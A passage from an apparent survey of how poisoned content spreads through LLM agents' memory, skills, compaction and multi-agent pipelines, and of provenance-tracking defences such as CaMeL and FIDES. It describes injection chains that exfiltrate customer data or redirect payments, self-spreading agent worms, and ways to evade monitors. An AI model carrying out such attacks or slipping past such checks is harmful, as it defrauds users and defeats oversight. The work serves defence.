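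The second kind searched a database of 3,000 entries. The attacker surrounded the instruction with sentences on many subjects so that unrelated requests would retrieve it. About 240 copies got into the database, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections, and a search that returned 50 entries included about 23 hostile ones. But the researchers first ran 300 tasks designed to lead the agent to hostile pages, which is more exposure than most attackers could arrange. The 240 copies made up about 8% of the database, whereas AgentPoison planted less than 0.3%.

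The attack's success rate depended heavily on the form of the memory. It was about 77% when the agent stored its raw history, about 12% when it stored written reflections on what had happened, and between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons from experience. Rewriting removed many hostile instructions, but those that survived could become general rules for the agent to follow.

### One chain, link by link

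A troubleshooting agent described by Yang, He and colleagues shows how contamination could spread from one channel to another. The agent searches the web for a fix and reads a guide with a hidden instruction to send the support ticket's text to an outside address. It saves the instruction as part of a note about what worked. Days later it retrieves the note for another customer's ticket and sends that customer's data out too.

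If the agent also writes skills, it could turn the outside request into a step in a support procedure, as in the earlier invoice example. It would then follow that skill when making tool calls on tickets for which it would never have retrieved the original note.

Earlier experiments measured most of these links separately:

| Link | Closest measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output to memory | MemoryDojo: five systems stored the hostile text in 61% to 99% of single-domain runs | Little about this link |
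| Memory to a later action | MemoryDojo: agents acted on the text in 14% to 24% of sessions that retrieved it | Little about this link |
| Task record to skill | Dash and colleagues: 58% of attempts put a hostile step into a skill on Hermes | Whether a step that came from memory would get through as often |
| Skill to tool call | Dash and colleagues: Hermes later followed 62% of those steps | Whether the agent would trust the step more after using it successfully |

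The studies in the table didn't follow one false statement through memory, into a skill and then into a tool call. Multiplying all four rates would give a misleading estimate, because they come from different agents, models and attacks, and because a statement that has survived one rewriting may be more likely to survive the next. Multiplying only the two Hermes rates gives about 36% for a shorter chain, from outside content to a skill and then to an action.

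Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a "Viral Agent Loop", in which an agent's output returns to the environment and other agents read it. They argue that an attack could spread itself this way without any flaw in the software's code, but they do not measure how often this would happen.

### When the path looks normal but the answer is wrong

Contamination can also spread through a group of agents by accident. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) studied this using 32 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions. Each task came with files, such as spreadsheets or recordings. They compared 614 pairs of runs across three models. In each pair, one run was clean and in the other they had corrupted the content extracted from the files, for example by swapping table columns or adding errors to scanned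 text.

To compare the paths, they reduced each run $\tau$ to a sequence $S(\tau)$ that records which agents and tools ran, but not what they wrote. The edit distance $\mathrm{ED}$ is the number of steps one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. For a clean run $\tau$ and a corrupted run $\tilde\tau$, the measure is

$$d(\tau,\tilde\tau)=\frac{\mathrm{ED}\big(S(\tau),S(\tilde\tau)\big)}{\max\big(|S(\tau)|,|S(\tilde\tau)|\big)}$$

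It is 0 when the steps are identical and 1 when the sequences have nothing in common. Repeated clean runs differed by only 0.05 on average, so most large differences came from the corruption.

| | Same result as the clean run | Different result |
|---|---|---|
| Similar path | 4.5% | 15.3% (silent corruption) |
| Different path | 40.3% (detour with recovery) | 39.9% |

The result changed in 55.2% of the runs, and in more than a quarter of those the change was not visible in the agents' steps. In one case, a watermark on an image caused the agents to leave out some of the fractions they were meant to list, although they took the same steps as before. In another, stray symbols in a spreadsheet increased the number of steps from three to nine, but the agents still reached the original result.

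Many safeguards look for failed tools, repeated attempts or high token use. Silent corruption shows none of these signs, and the median silently corrupted run used as many tokens as its clean counterpart. Successful detours used 1.5 times as many, so a strict token limit could stop a recovery while letting a silent error through.

"Recovery" here means that the run matched the clean result, even if that result was wrong. GPT-5-mini recovered through a detour in 48.6% of its runs, compared with 35.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. The study stopped at the end of each task, but an agent that saves successful runs to memory could easily save a silently corrupted one, because it looks like an ordinary success.

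### Four agents in a row

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, measured spread along a fixed line of agents, from a planner to an executor, then a specialist, and finally a validator. All four were GPT-4o-mini with different instructions and separate contexts. Wang gave the false or unwanted content, such as an instruction always to recommend one programming language, only to the planner.

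The experiment had three set-ups, with 100 runs each. In the 100 runs without a defence, the planner's output was contaminated 40 times, the executor's 47, the specialist's 72 and the validator's 75. All four outputs were contaminated in 39 runs.

Wang describes this as contamination growing 1.9-fold along the line, but 25 of the 35 additional cases appeared at the specialist. Everything entered through the planner, yet in at least 35 runs the planner's output looked clean and the validator's was contaminated. The planner may have passed on a preference that became visible only when a later agent had to make a choice. If so, the later agents were revealing contamination as well as adding to it, and checking only the planner's behaviour would have missed it.

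The other two set-ups checked the work at each handover. One blocked all contamination of the final output, and the other let through 4%. The perfect result is an upper limit, because the checker could compare each output with a reference produced before the contamination, and deployed systems seldom have one.

### One wrong subtotal

Unlike agents in a line, which can pass on their full work, an agent that compacts its context passes on only a summary. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) tested how this affects a mistake. In each chain, a model saw one purchase at a time and gave the running total. Software then compressed the exchange into a note of at most 200 characters, which was all the model kept for the next step. Kwon planted a wrong subtotal at the first step.

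If purchase $k$ consists of $q_k$ items at price $p_k$, the true total is $T_k=T_{k-1}+p_kq_k$. A model that remembers only its last total $\hat T_{k-1}$ computes

$$\hat T_k=\hat T_{k-1}+p_kq_k$$

If the first subtotal is wrong by $\varepsilon$ and the model does all its later sums correctly, then $\hat T_k-T_k=\varepsilon$ at every later step. The error does not grow, but every later total is wrong.

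After the last purchase, a correction pointed out where the mistake was without giving the right answer. The table compares notes that kept the conclusion with notes that kept the list of purchases:

| Purchases | Wrong totals, conclusion kept: Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong totals, conclusion kept: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Corrected at the end, list kept: Llama | Corrected at the end, list kept: Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
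| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 88% | 100% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 75% | 69% |
| 8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 0% | 0% |

Neither model could correct the final total after eight purchases when only the conclusion was in memory. In a control without the planted error, every total was right, so repeated compression alone did not cause mistakes. The test used only 24 chains for Llama and 16 for Sonnet, but the pattern was nearly the same for a small model and a much stronger one.

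### What compaction throws away

A small example from Kwon shows why the corrections failed. A customer buys seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. Someone wrongly records the cost of the pens as $27 instead of $18, and the agent writes a summary that gives the total as $55 without quantities or prices. If the user later says that the price of the pens was wrong, the agent can't recalculate the total from the summary. A note listing the quantity and price of each item would take up about as much space and let the agent fix the error.

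Ordinary summaries often omit details needed to correct an error. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B summarised conversations of about 25 turns in which an easily overlooked rule, such as a tax exemption, determined an amount of money. GPT-4o-mini then tried to correct a wrong amount using the summary. Its success rate fell from 46% to 0% as the summaries got shorter, but stayed between 56% and 82% when Llama was told to keep whatever was needed to recalculate the amount. With ordinary summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated the wrong amount in up to 39% of trials, but it never did so with an empty memory.

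Keeping the source works only while it fits. By the eighth purchase in the running-total test, the list no longer fit in the 200 characters, and corrections failed completely. A shortened list can also introduce a new error. In all 96 tests with incomplete lists, Claude Opus 4.8 added up the remaining items and presented the result as the full total. With an added line giving the number of missing items, it flagged the problem or declined to answer in 94 of 96 cases, but Llama flagged only 6. A simple program can do the check instead of the model. Before the shortened note is saved, the program recalculates the total from it and compares the result with the full list. This caught all 456 incomplete notes.

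These tests used arithmetic, where it is clear which facts determine the answer. For a summary of a legal dispute or a customer's complaint, software can't easily identify which information a future correction will require.

### What stops a chain

A model may reject a false statement that contradicts what it learned in training. In Wang's tests, Llama 3.1 8B corrected claims such as the Eiffel Tower being in Lyon, but it followed an injected preference in all ten trials after ten further turns. Nothing it had learned contradicted the preference. Two Qwen models had adopted even the false facts by the twentieth turn.

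Asking an agent to check its own work is unreliable if the contamination is still in its context. Claude Sonnet 4's contamination rate rose from 70% to 80% when it checked itself, though the difference was only two runs in 20. A separate call with a clean context worked better, reducing contamination by between 20% and 79% across eight models, with a median of 36.5%. These results are a more realistic guide to what boundary checks can achieve than the perfect score in the four-agent test, because this method needs no reference answer.

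Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares a model's input with its output and blocks suspicious copying. It detected every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless emails. The filter would probably miss a false claim that each agent restates in its own words. In Lee and Tiwari's tests, labelling messages from other agents lowered the attack success rate by only 5%, but combining labels with a special symbol between words stopped every attack. Those attacks were written by hand, and the researchers had already found a way around the symbol when it was used alone. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four changes to the structure of a six-agent system reduced the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2% across 14 attack routes.

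Keeping raw history gives an agent what it needs to correct honest mistakes, but it can also make attacks worse. In the *Zombie Agents* experiment, raw history preserved hostile instructions far better than rewritten lessons did. One way to reconcile the two findings is to keep the original material where a checking program can use it, but out of the agent's normal context. Neither study tested that arrangement.

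An agent also needs a safe alternative to acting on a doubtful memory. Kwon tested agents in a simulated shop, where they were required to take some action even though their memory lacked the details of a customer's exchange. GPT-5.4 always passed the case to a human when it had a tool to do so. Without that tool, it made the wrong exchange 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so 4% of the time and usually refused to act.

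### Has a large cascade happened?

By 2026, researchers had moved from purpose-built assistants to software that people use. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a self-copying attack that uses agents' configuration files and skills, and presents it as the first complete chain of this kind in a production-scale ecosystem. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that spreads between several agent frameworks through files that the agents load automatically, without any user action. In both attacks, text passed through several channels and reached new agents. Both were research demonstrations, so they don't establish how far a worm would spread among real users with different settings and permissions.

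*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveyed 36 incidents, including researchers' demonstrations. One of them, AgentHopper, spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories. The attacker kept control by sending further commands through prompts in only two of the 36. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that Morris II proved that a worm spreading between agents was feasible, but was not an outbreak on public email systems.

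In the larger real-world campaigns, ClawHavoc and the recommendation poisoning that Microsoft found, people spread the contamination, so neither is evidence that it passes from agent to agent on a large scale.

An accidental cascade would be harder to document than a worm, which leaves recognisable copies of its text that investigators can search for. If one agent summarises a wrong figure and another turns it into a procedure, there may be no matching text to find, and the tasks would look successful in the logs.

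## 2025 to 2026: tracking where information came from

In information-flow control, software outside the model labels each piece of data with its origin, keeps the label attached as the data moves, and checks the labels before the agent acts. The check doesn't depend on wording, so rephrasing doesn't help an attacker. By contrast, a filter that matches text misses a falsehood that an agent has restated in its own words, and better training only lowers the odds that an attack succeeds.

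### Labels and how they combine

An origin label records where a piece of data came from and how far the system may trust it. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The user's request gets a T and a stranger's web page gets a U. When software combines several pieces of data, the result takes the label of the least trusted piece. If $\sqcup$ stands for combining, then

$$T\sqcup T=T,\qquad T\sqcup U=U,\qquad U\sqcup U=U$$

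A language model complicates this because nobody can say exactly which parts of its context influenced which words of its answer. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore give the answer the combined label of everything in the context. They also use separate secrecy labels, which list who may read each document. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a text based on both.

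Suppose a company's agent has to pay a builder. It reads the signed contract, which comes from the company's own records, and an email announcing that the builder has a new bank account. The agent summarises both documents in one paragraph and then asks the payment tool to send $8,000 to the new account. The labels develop as follows:

1. The contract has label T and the email has label U.
2. The summary draws on both, so its label is $T\sqcup U=U$.
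3. The agent wrote the payment request from the summary, so the request also has label U.
4. The payment tool accepts only requests with label T, so the software blocks the payment.

The software blocked the payment without anyone having to notice that the email was fraudulent. But it would also have blocked an honest payment if the email had only said thank you, because the summary mixes the two documents. To avoid this, the agent could take the amount and account number directly from the contract, as separate values with label T, and keep the email out of the payment request.

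### Non-interference

The formal goal behind these rules is non-interference, which means that changing untrusted input cannot change protected actions. Let $x$ be the trusted input, $u$ the untrusted input and $A(x,u)$ the protected actions that follow. Non-interference requires

$$A(x,u)=A(x,u')\quad\text{for all } x,\,u,\,u'$$

In the example, if the contract and the user's request stay the same, the company must pay the same amount to the same account whatever the email contains.

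Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, proved a version of this property for agents written in a small programming language, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. Their theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. It makes one exception, common in this field, by allowing untrusted data to affect whether a run finishes, and it counts a run that a policy blocks as unfinished. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, changing only the untrusted data cannot change the protected results when both runs finish, so an attacker can stop a payment but not redirect it.

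Real models are random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let $\mu(q)$ and $\nu(q)$ be the probabilities of a protected result $q$ under two different emails, and let $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ be the probabilities that the run doesn't finish. Then

$$\frac12\sum_q|\mu(q)-\nu(q)|\;\le\;\frac{d_\mu+d_\nu}{2}$$

If 10% of runs fail to finish with one email and 20% with the other, the difference on the left is at most 0.15. If every run finishes, the email has no effect on protected results.

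### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. It extends a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planning model receives the user's request, but no tool outputs. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
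2. An interpreter runs the program. It calls the tools and stores each result in a variable, with labels for its source and permitted readers.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another labelled variable, which the planning model never reads.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy on the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

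For example, a user might ask the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting. The program has three steps: read the channel, extract the address and send the message. A hostile post in the channel cannot add a fourth step, because the program already exists when the agent reads the post. The post might still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and only the labels help against that. They mark the address as coming from an untrusted channel, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message.

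*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows, but it cannot add a new tool call. The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover the hostile tool descriptions that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

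CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with the policies than without them. Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. Without policies, it completed 66.7% of the runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it completed 37.5% with either model, though the margin of error is about 27 points because there were only 16 tasks. But every attack on CaMeL with policies failed.

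Planning first provides much of the protection, even without labels. Garby and colleagues paired the banking tasks with nine attacks each, and in 97 of the 144 pairs the attack needed a tool call that a sensible plan for the user's task would never contain. But this protection can fail. When a user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file precisely, the planning model wrote a loop that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained. Without policies, this gave an attacker who controlled the file nearly the same power as the planner.

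CaMeL also needs a planning model that can write working programs. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open models, most of them small, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of episodes. Their defence, which doesn't need the model to write a program, sets every action that changes something before the agent reads any tool output. It allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target. Under attack, agents using it completed 29.0% of tasks, about the same as CaMeL's 27.2%, with less than a fifth of the tokens.

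### FIDES: hiding what would taint the context

CaMeL's planner writes its full program before any tool returns data. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the model choose one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, but controls what the model reads.

The context starts out trusted. When a tool returns data, the software compares each field's label with the context's label. It shows the model any field that is at least as trusted as the context and stores the rest in variables, showing the model only their names. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it. If the model reads a variable, the context becomes untrusted and the policies block sensitive actions from then on.

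The model can also query a quarantined model about the variable and restrict the form of the answer. Suppose the user wants the agent to create a calendar entry if any recent email contains a meeting request. The quarantined model returns yes or no, and a second query puts the date and participants directly into a variable. The emails then contribute one bit of information to the agent's decision. A strict policy would still block the entry, so the operator has to decide that one bit is an acceptable risk before the agent can create it.

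FIDES guarantees that a consequential tool call goes ahead only if its labels satisfy the operator's policy. Its guarantee for secrets is weaker than non-interference. It prevents the agent from copying a secret into a message to an outsider, but the outsider may still learn something about the secret from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues argue that full non-interference would forbid almost any public action after the agent read a secret.

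They tested FIDES on all four of AgentDojo's domains with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
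| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies cut the ordinary agent's average success rate across the four domains from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered 8 of the 42 lost percentage points. Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's trouble handling variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

The perfect security result depends on labels that a real operator wouldn't have. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. An operator has no list of future attacks, and if it labels a field as trusted by mistake, FIDES will show that field to the model.

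### Where the tracking stops

Labels protect information only where the system keeps track of them, and Garby and colleagues found a gap in the tracking inside CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a variable starts out as "rich", with a public label, and the program changes it to "not rich" only if the user's secret bank balance is low. CaMeL makes the variable's label secret when it runs the change. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the variable stays public even though its value reveals that the balance is high. An email that depends on the variable can then leak that information.

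They found another gap just outside the interpreter. When a program fails, ordinary code that doesn't track labels requests a new program and runs it. Each attempt can reveal one bit, such as whether a policy blocked the program, and enough attempts can reveal a whole secret.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that labels can also be lost when one agent passes information to another. They used CaMeL in a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of the job applicants on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction to send the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated this instruction as data. The coordinator then put the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats such requests as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner read the hostile instruction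 and added an email to the attacker.

The proposed fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. In the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is too small to be strong evidence for separate channels, so the job applicant attack is the better argument for them.

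### Labels disappear when text is saved

Long-term memory creates a similar gap, but the agent may use a memory months after saving it. In the invoice example, FIDES would label the hostile email as untrusted in session 1. If the write rule then saves a sentence about the user's preferences as plain text, nothing in session 9 shows that the sentence came from the email. Trusting every memory would let the attacker influence the agent, while trusting none would stop the agent from acting on anything the user had asked it to remember.

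Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often a model omits the source when it condenses what it has read into a memory. In cases based on AgentDojo, between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or a confirmed choice. The six models that wrote the memories were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. In a set of synthetic cases, memories written by the largest model led to the unauthorised action 93.3% of the time. A prompt filter did not change this rate, because the rewritten memories no longer looked like attacks.

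Their defence applies the combination rule to each claim in a memory. If $\mathrm{supp}(q)$ is the set of sources behind a claim $q$, then

$$\mathrm{auth}(q)\le\min_{o\in \mathrm{supp}(q)}\mathrm{auth}(o)$$

so the claim has no more authority than its least trusted source. The platform records the sources in fields that the model cannot edit. Before a tool call, a program works out which memories supplied the arguments and compares their authority with the risk of the action. Outside content is good enough for looking something up, but a purchase needs a recorded confirmation from the user. No unauthorised high-risk action got past this check in the tests. It depends on the platform recording every source correctly, and a wrong label would give an attacker's text the user's authority.

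### Tracing a memory's ancestors

A digital signature can prove that the agent wrote a memory, but it cannot show whether a hostile web page influenced what the agent wrote. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore combines signatures with a record of which earlier entries influenced each new one and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every link between an outside source and an entry is stronger than a set threshold, the entry becomes untrusted. The agent can still read it but cannot use it to justify a sensitive action.

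In a scripted test without live models, this stopped all three kinds of memory poisoning Ouyang and Hou tried, while signatures alone stopped one. They also ran six banking attacks against a live agent they had deliberately made vulnerable. All six succeeded without the family tree, and none succeeded with it.

The weak point is the estimate of influence. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose estimates fade as a chain of rewrites gets longer, so that the $K$th link has strength

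$$w_K=0.9\times 0.7^{\,K-1}$$

The first five links then have strengths of 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 catches an attack after four rewrites but misses it after five. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of no more than 0.10 for chains of that length, but a lower threshold will also mark more harmless entries as untrusted.

### Authority bound to origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes software that labels each memory entry when it is written, based on the channel its content came through, instead of estimating influence. Anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted. This is meant to prevent attackers from disguising the origin of hostile text by getting the agent to summarise it in its own words, getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or planting several entries that appear to confirm one another.

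When the agent proposes a consequential action, such as a payment, the software looks at the value that matters most, here the payee:

1. If no untrusted memory suggested the payee, the payment goes ahead.
2. If one did, the payment goes ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the payee, such as a supplier register and a bank.
3. Without such confirmation, the user has to authorise this exact payment. The authorisation works once and lapses if any detail changes.
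4. Otherwise the software refuses.

Louck wrote a small model of this system, with three memory entries and up to two sessions, and had a program check all 3,270 states the model could reach. None broke the security rule, and the program also verified that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. When the decision depended instead on an entry's content or on links that a rewrite can break, the program found an attack in three steps: storing the hostile text, paraphrasing it and acting on it. Louck extends the safety result to any number of entries and sessions with an argument on paper, which no program has yet checked in full.

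In tests on eight leading models, attacks that disguised their origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against other kinds of defence and never against this one. Legitimate tasks still worked. The proof assumes that the labels are correct when written. An attacker who takes over a trusted tool also gets its label, so Louck requires two sources, but two registers that copy from each other aren't independent. The rule covers only actions, so an untrusted memory can still distort what the agent tells the user.

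### When the summary takes the user's place

Compaction can erase the record of where information came from in the middle of a session. This is a particular problem for defences such as Progent, which read the user's latest message, work out which actions it permits and block everything else. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the software inserted the model's summary as a user message, which is where these defences look for the user's request.

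In one case, a user asked a banking agent about spending in March. One of the transactions contained an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocked the payment because answering the question didn't require one. After compaction, the summary listed the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then derived new permissions from the summary, and these allowed one transfer, to the attacker's account.

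The attack also worked without an instruction. The user had named the account for the rent, but a notice the agent read gave a different account as a plain fact. When the user later asked the agent to pay the rent, permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 91% or 59% of cases, depending on which model wrote the permissions. Permissions based on the user's own words never allowed payment to that account.

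Fei and colleagues proved that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a system accepts an account number from a genuine record, and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. If the system has only the text to go on, then

$$p_L-p_A\le \mathrm{TV}(P_L,P_A)$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of the text with a genuine and with a forged record. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If a forgery looks exactly like a genuine record, the system accepts both equally often.

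Their remedy lets the agent read the summary but has the defence read only the user's own messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and keeps word for word and in order. If a message is missing or altered, the agent cannot act until the problem is fixed. None of the attacker's actions succeeded in 40 attacked episodes, and eight attacks designed for this defence also failed. An attacker may still be able to halt the agent. If the user says to pay whatever account is on the notice, the user's message doesn't identify the right account, so the software has to authenticate the notice itself.

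### Reconstructing the path afterwards

Many agents already in use keep logs but no labels. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, introduce NeuroTaint, which uses these logs to determine whether untrusted content reached a sensitive action. It looks for similar meaning as well as matching words, so it can follow text that the agent has paraphrased. If it finds no trace, it replaces the suspect source with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have acted the same way. It also records where stored memories came from, so it can connect a document from Monday with a report from Thursday.

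On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, 92.1% of NeuroTaint's alarms were correct and it found 93.5% of the real flows. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because its developers built the benchmark around the kinds of flow it was designed to find. Its main limitation is that it works only after the agent has acted, so it can explain a payment to an attacker but can't prevent it.

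### Skills: free to learn, fixed permissions

Labels work less well for skills than for memories, because a skill is meant to tell the agent what to do. Checking a skill before installation isn't enough either. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a skill whose code sends an email and whose instructions tell the model what to write. The code stays the same, but one version of the instructions uses a fixed template and another has the model copy a password from its context. They prove that if a reviewer's evidence is the same for a safe version and a leaking one, a sound review process has to keep both under supervision. PACE therefore checks each tool call against what the user's request authorises, just before the call runs.

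*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to agents that write their own skills. The operator sets a ceiling on what the agent may do, and the software computes a hash of it that anyone can verify. The agent may change its memory, skills and even its model, but not the ceiling, which only an update signed by the operator can raise. A gate evaluates each action by its effect, such as reading a password or altering a test, regardless of what the agent calls it.

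The probability that the agent exceeds its ceiling at least once in $n$ actions is at most

$$\delta_A(n)+\delta_{\text{impl}}+\delta_{\text{hash}}$$

The terms are the probabilities that the gate underestimates an effect, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone defeats the hash. None of them depends on what the agent has learned, so even a thoroughly contaminated skill library cannot raise the upper bound.

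The gate also has to check combinations of skills. An operator may permit one skill that reads a password file and another that sends data over the network, but an agent that uses them in sequence can leak the password. The gate can catch this only if it treats the flow of secret data to the network as a separate effect that needs its own permission.

Protection therefore depends almost entirely on how well the gate recognises effects. Qin and colleagues tried 32 ways of disguising forbidden actions. A list of banned words let 75% of them through, while a monitor that followed each action as it ran let none through. They acknowledge that nobody has built a reliable monitor for arbitrary commands and scripts. The ceiling must also be specific. If an operator allows an agent to email invoices to anyone, the contaminated skill in the invoice example can send a copy to the attacker without exceeding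 its permissions. A list of approved addresses would prevent this.

### Does almost everything end up untrusted?

Critics of information-flow control have long complained that labels only become more restrictive, which is mainly a problem for systems that put one label on the whole context. In those systems, an agent that reads one stranger's email has an untrusted context for the rest of the session, which can stop it from completing tasks. The ordinary agent succeeded on 20% of Slack tasks, and FIDES more than doubled that rate by keeping untrusted text in variables.

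Another remedy is endorsement, which means deliberately treating a particular untrusted value as trusted. Garby and colleagues let the planning model choose which values to endorse before it reads any outside data. When they removed this option, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) leave the decision to the user or to a model acting as a checker. A sensitive tool can use a value from untrusted memory only after the user or checker has confirmed that exact value for that tool. They proved this property in Lean, and none of *Trojan Hippo*'s memory attacks succeeded in their tests. However, the confirmation stays valid, so a user who approves an account for a small refund has also approved it for a large transfer next month. Costa and colleagues also warn that people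 who receive many such requests stop reading them.

### What if outside data has to steer the agent?

Some tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads. According to Costa and colleagues, the right sequence of actions depends on tool outputs in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. Jiang, Bai and colleagues note that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in *AgentDyn*, a benchmark where tasks change as the agent works.

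Systems that track where information came from usually let a little untrusted information through. FIDES limits it to yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) extends this to a small set of restricted data types, so that a coding agent can learn what kind of bug a report describes without reading the report. A hostile instruction is hard to fit into such an answer. But ten yes-or-no answers can together distinguish 1,024 cases, and even one answer can do harm if it decides whether the agent makes a payment.

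Restricted answers don't help when the user lets a document decide what the agent does. The agent that Garby and colleagues built resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the agent was following the user's instruction to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL failed on the same task, and its developers regard such cases as outside what it is meant to prevent. Without endorsement, the software blocks the attack, but it also blocks the task when nobody has tampered with the file.

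### When a trusted source is wrong

A label records where a statement came from, not whether it is true. Jiang, Bai and colleagues say explicitly that "trusted" in PerMIT means only that the user typed or approved a value. A company's own records may list an account that a supplier closed last year, and every system in this section would let the agent pay it. These systems would also accept the overgeneralised notes that Liang and colleagues studied. Mathematical models of memory likewise imply that marking origins reduces errors only to the extent that the marks correlate with truth.

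*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between what influenced a decision and what supports it. A false memory can lead an agent to make a payment without being evidence that the payment is due. A complete record of influences would show that the agent used the memory, but someone would still have to check the memory against the facts.

Once the mistake is discovered, an operator can still use that record to delete everything derived from the bad entry, as Shang and colleagues did with the descendants of faulty skills. This works equally well whether the entry came from an attacker's email or an honest error in the company's own files.

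## 2026: mathematical models of contamination in a loop

The proofs behind origin labels establish what untrusted data can influence, but not how much contamination an agent will accumulate. An operator also needs to know whether a few false entries will fade, settle at some level or come to dominate. In 2026 researchers modelled this for single memories, skill libraries and groups of agents. Formal analyses of cascades therefore now exist, but not for an agent whose tools, memory and skills all feed one another.

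### An agent that marks its own work

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that grades each finished task and stores it with the grade. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves earlier ones and relies on those with good grades. It isn't given the right answers, so it may give a wrong answer a good grade and later use it as an example.

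Let $p$ be the share of trusted episodes that are wrong. The agent's error rate on new tasks is

$$e = e_0 + \kappa p$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here $e_0$ is the error rate with a clean memory, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly wrong memories cause new errors. Let $\ell$ be the chance that the agent accepts a wrong episode as correct, and $s$ the chance that it accepts a right one. A share $e\ell$ of all new episodes is then wrong but accepted, and a share $(1-e)s$ is right and accepted. Among the newly trusted episodes, the wrong share is

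$$q(p) = \frac{e\ell}{e\ell + (1-e)s}$$

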